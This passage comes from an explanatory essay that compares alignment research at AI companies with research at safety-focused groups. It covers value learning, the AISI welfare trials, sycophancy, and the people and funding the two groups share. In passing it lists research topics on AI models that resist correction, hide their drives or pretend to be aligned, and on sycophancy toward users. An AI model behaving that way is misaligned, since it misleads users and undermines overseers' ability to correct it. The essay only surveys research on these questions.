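| Control of untrusted models | 5–50 | 22 |
| Quality of human preference data | 20–50 | 5 |
| Assistance games | No estimate | 5 |

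The first row consists largely of company staff who train models for release, so Critch was right that industry would supply the labour. The last row covers work that follows directly from CHAI's cooperative game. It is very small, with five publications, and even among these, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is about helping people without first working out what they want.

These figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They also defined safety as preventing large unintended harm from future systems, which would exclude most studies of today's customers.

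Many researchers think their work would help if values are hard to specify, but few of them study anyone's values. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the problem that "Value is fragile and hard to specify", compared with 6 for the problem that machines may resist correction. However, the 24 include sparse coding and the filtering of training data.

Safety-focused groups still work on value learning. A CHAI researcher put value learning and specification at the top of *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), while admitting a probable bias towards familiar areas. MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, describes in *AI Value Alignment* a course of supervised research on better psychological models of how people express preferences. Companies need very similar models to interpret their ratings correctly.

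### Compared with companies

The table compares the two groups on what they have mostly done so far.

| | AI companies | Safety-focused groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Days or weeks, with a few studies that last a year | Years ahead for machines, usually a single session for people |
| Whose preferences | Customers and paid raters | Operators, raters or humanity in general |
| Publication | Selective | Usual, though some groups publish nothing |
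| Use in products | Direct | Only if a company adopts the result |

Safety research that takes a long-term view of technology may still rely on short experiments. A researcher working on systems that may exist in ten years may, for example, have a rater judge a debate that lasts half an hour. Studies that follow one person for a year are as rare among these groups as among companies.

*Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, Anthropic's list of suggestions for outside researchers, includes sycophancy, the tendency to please users, alongside questions about whether a model hides its drives or pretends to be aligned. The list treats sycophancy as a clue about the model, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied it because of its effect on users.

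The most important exception is at AISI, whose researchers helped run both large British trials described earlier, the one that followed people for weeks after a chatbot gave them personal advice and the month-long one on warm and cold chatbots. These are among the best studies of whether chatbots leave people better off, and both published results that a company would have little reason to advertise. A safety-focused group can evidently fill the gap when it has public money and a team assigned to the task. AISI's alignment researchers have different priorities. According to UK AISI, they aim to prove that debate can make models honest, and they treat human input as one of several remaining gaps.

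RLHF is still the best example safety researchers have of their work being used in products, but companies adopted it because it helped sell their products. A safety group that discovered how to get people off their phones by eleven at night would have to persuade companies to use the method for some reason other than sales.

### The same people and the same money

The two groups overlap, which makes the comparison less informative. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the non-profit Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Dario Amodei, who co-authored the 2017 experiments with backflips, now runs Anthropic. Shah works at Google DeepMind. Ryan Lowe helped lead the RLHF project that OpenAI reported in 2022 and later co-wrote the Meaning Alignment Institute's study of 500 Americans, which OpenAI partly funded.

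Some people work at a company and a university at once. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan describes her new role in charge of AI safety at Google DeepMind, then, with her "Berkeley hat on," discusses what happens when reward models are based on wrong assumptions about people. She was also one of the four researchers behind the cooperative game. A company with staff like this can hardly be unaware of the problem, but safety teams are small. Arb Research estimates that they make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies.

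Companies also fund outside research. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. AISI invites applicants to look for ideas in the research agendas of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

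None of this proves that companies steer the grants. AISI chose the projects with outside reviewers, and the projects needed funders. But organizations that share people and money tend to develop similar ideas about which questions count as alignment, even if nobody applies pressure. As with the universities' papers, it is therefore hard to tell whether safety-focused groups neglect users' long-term welfare for their own reasons or because they have adopted the companies' priorities.
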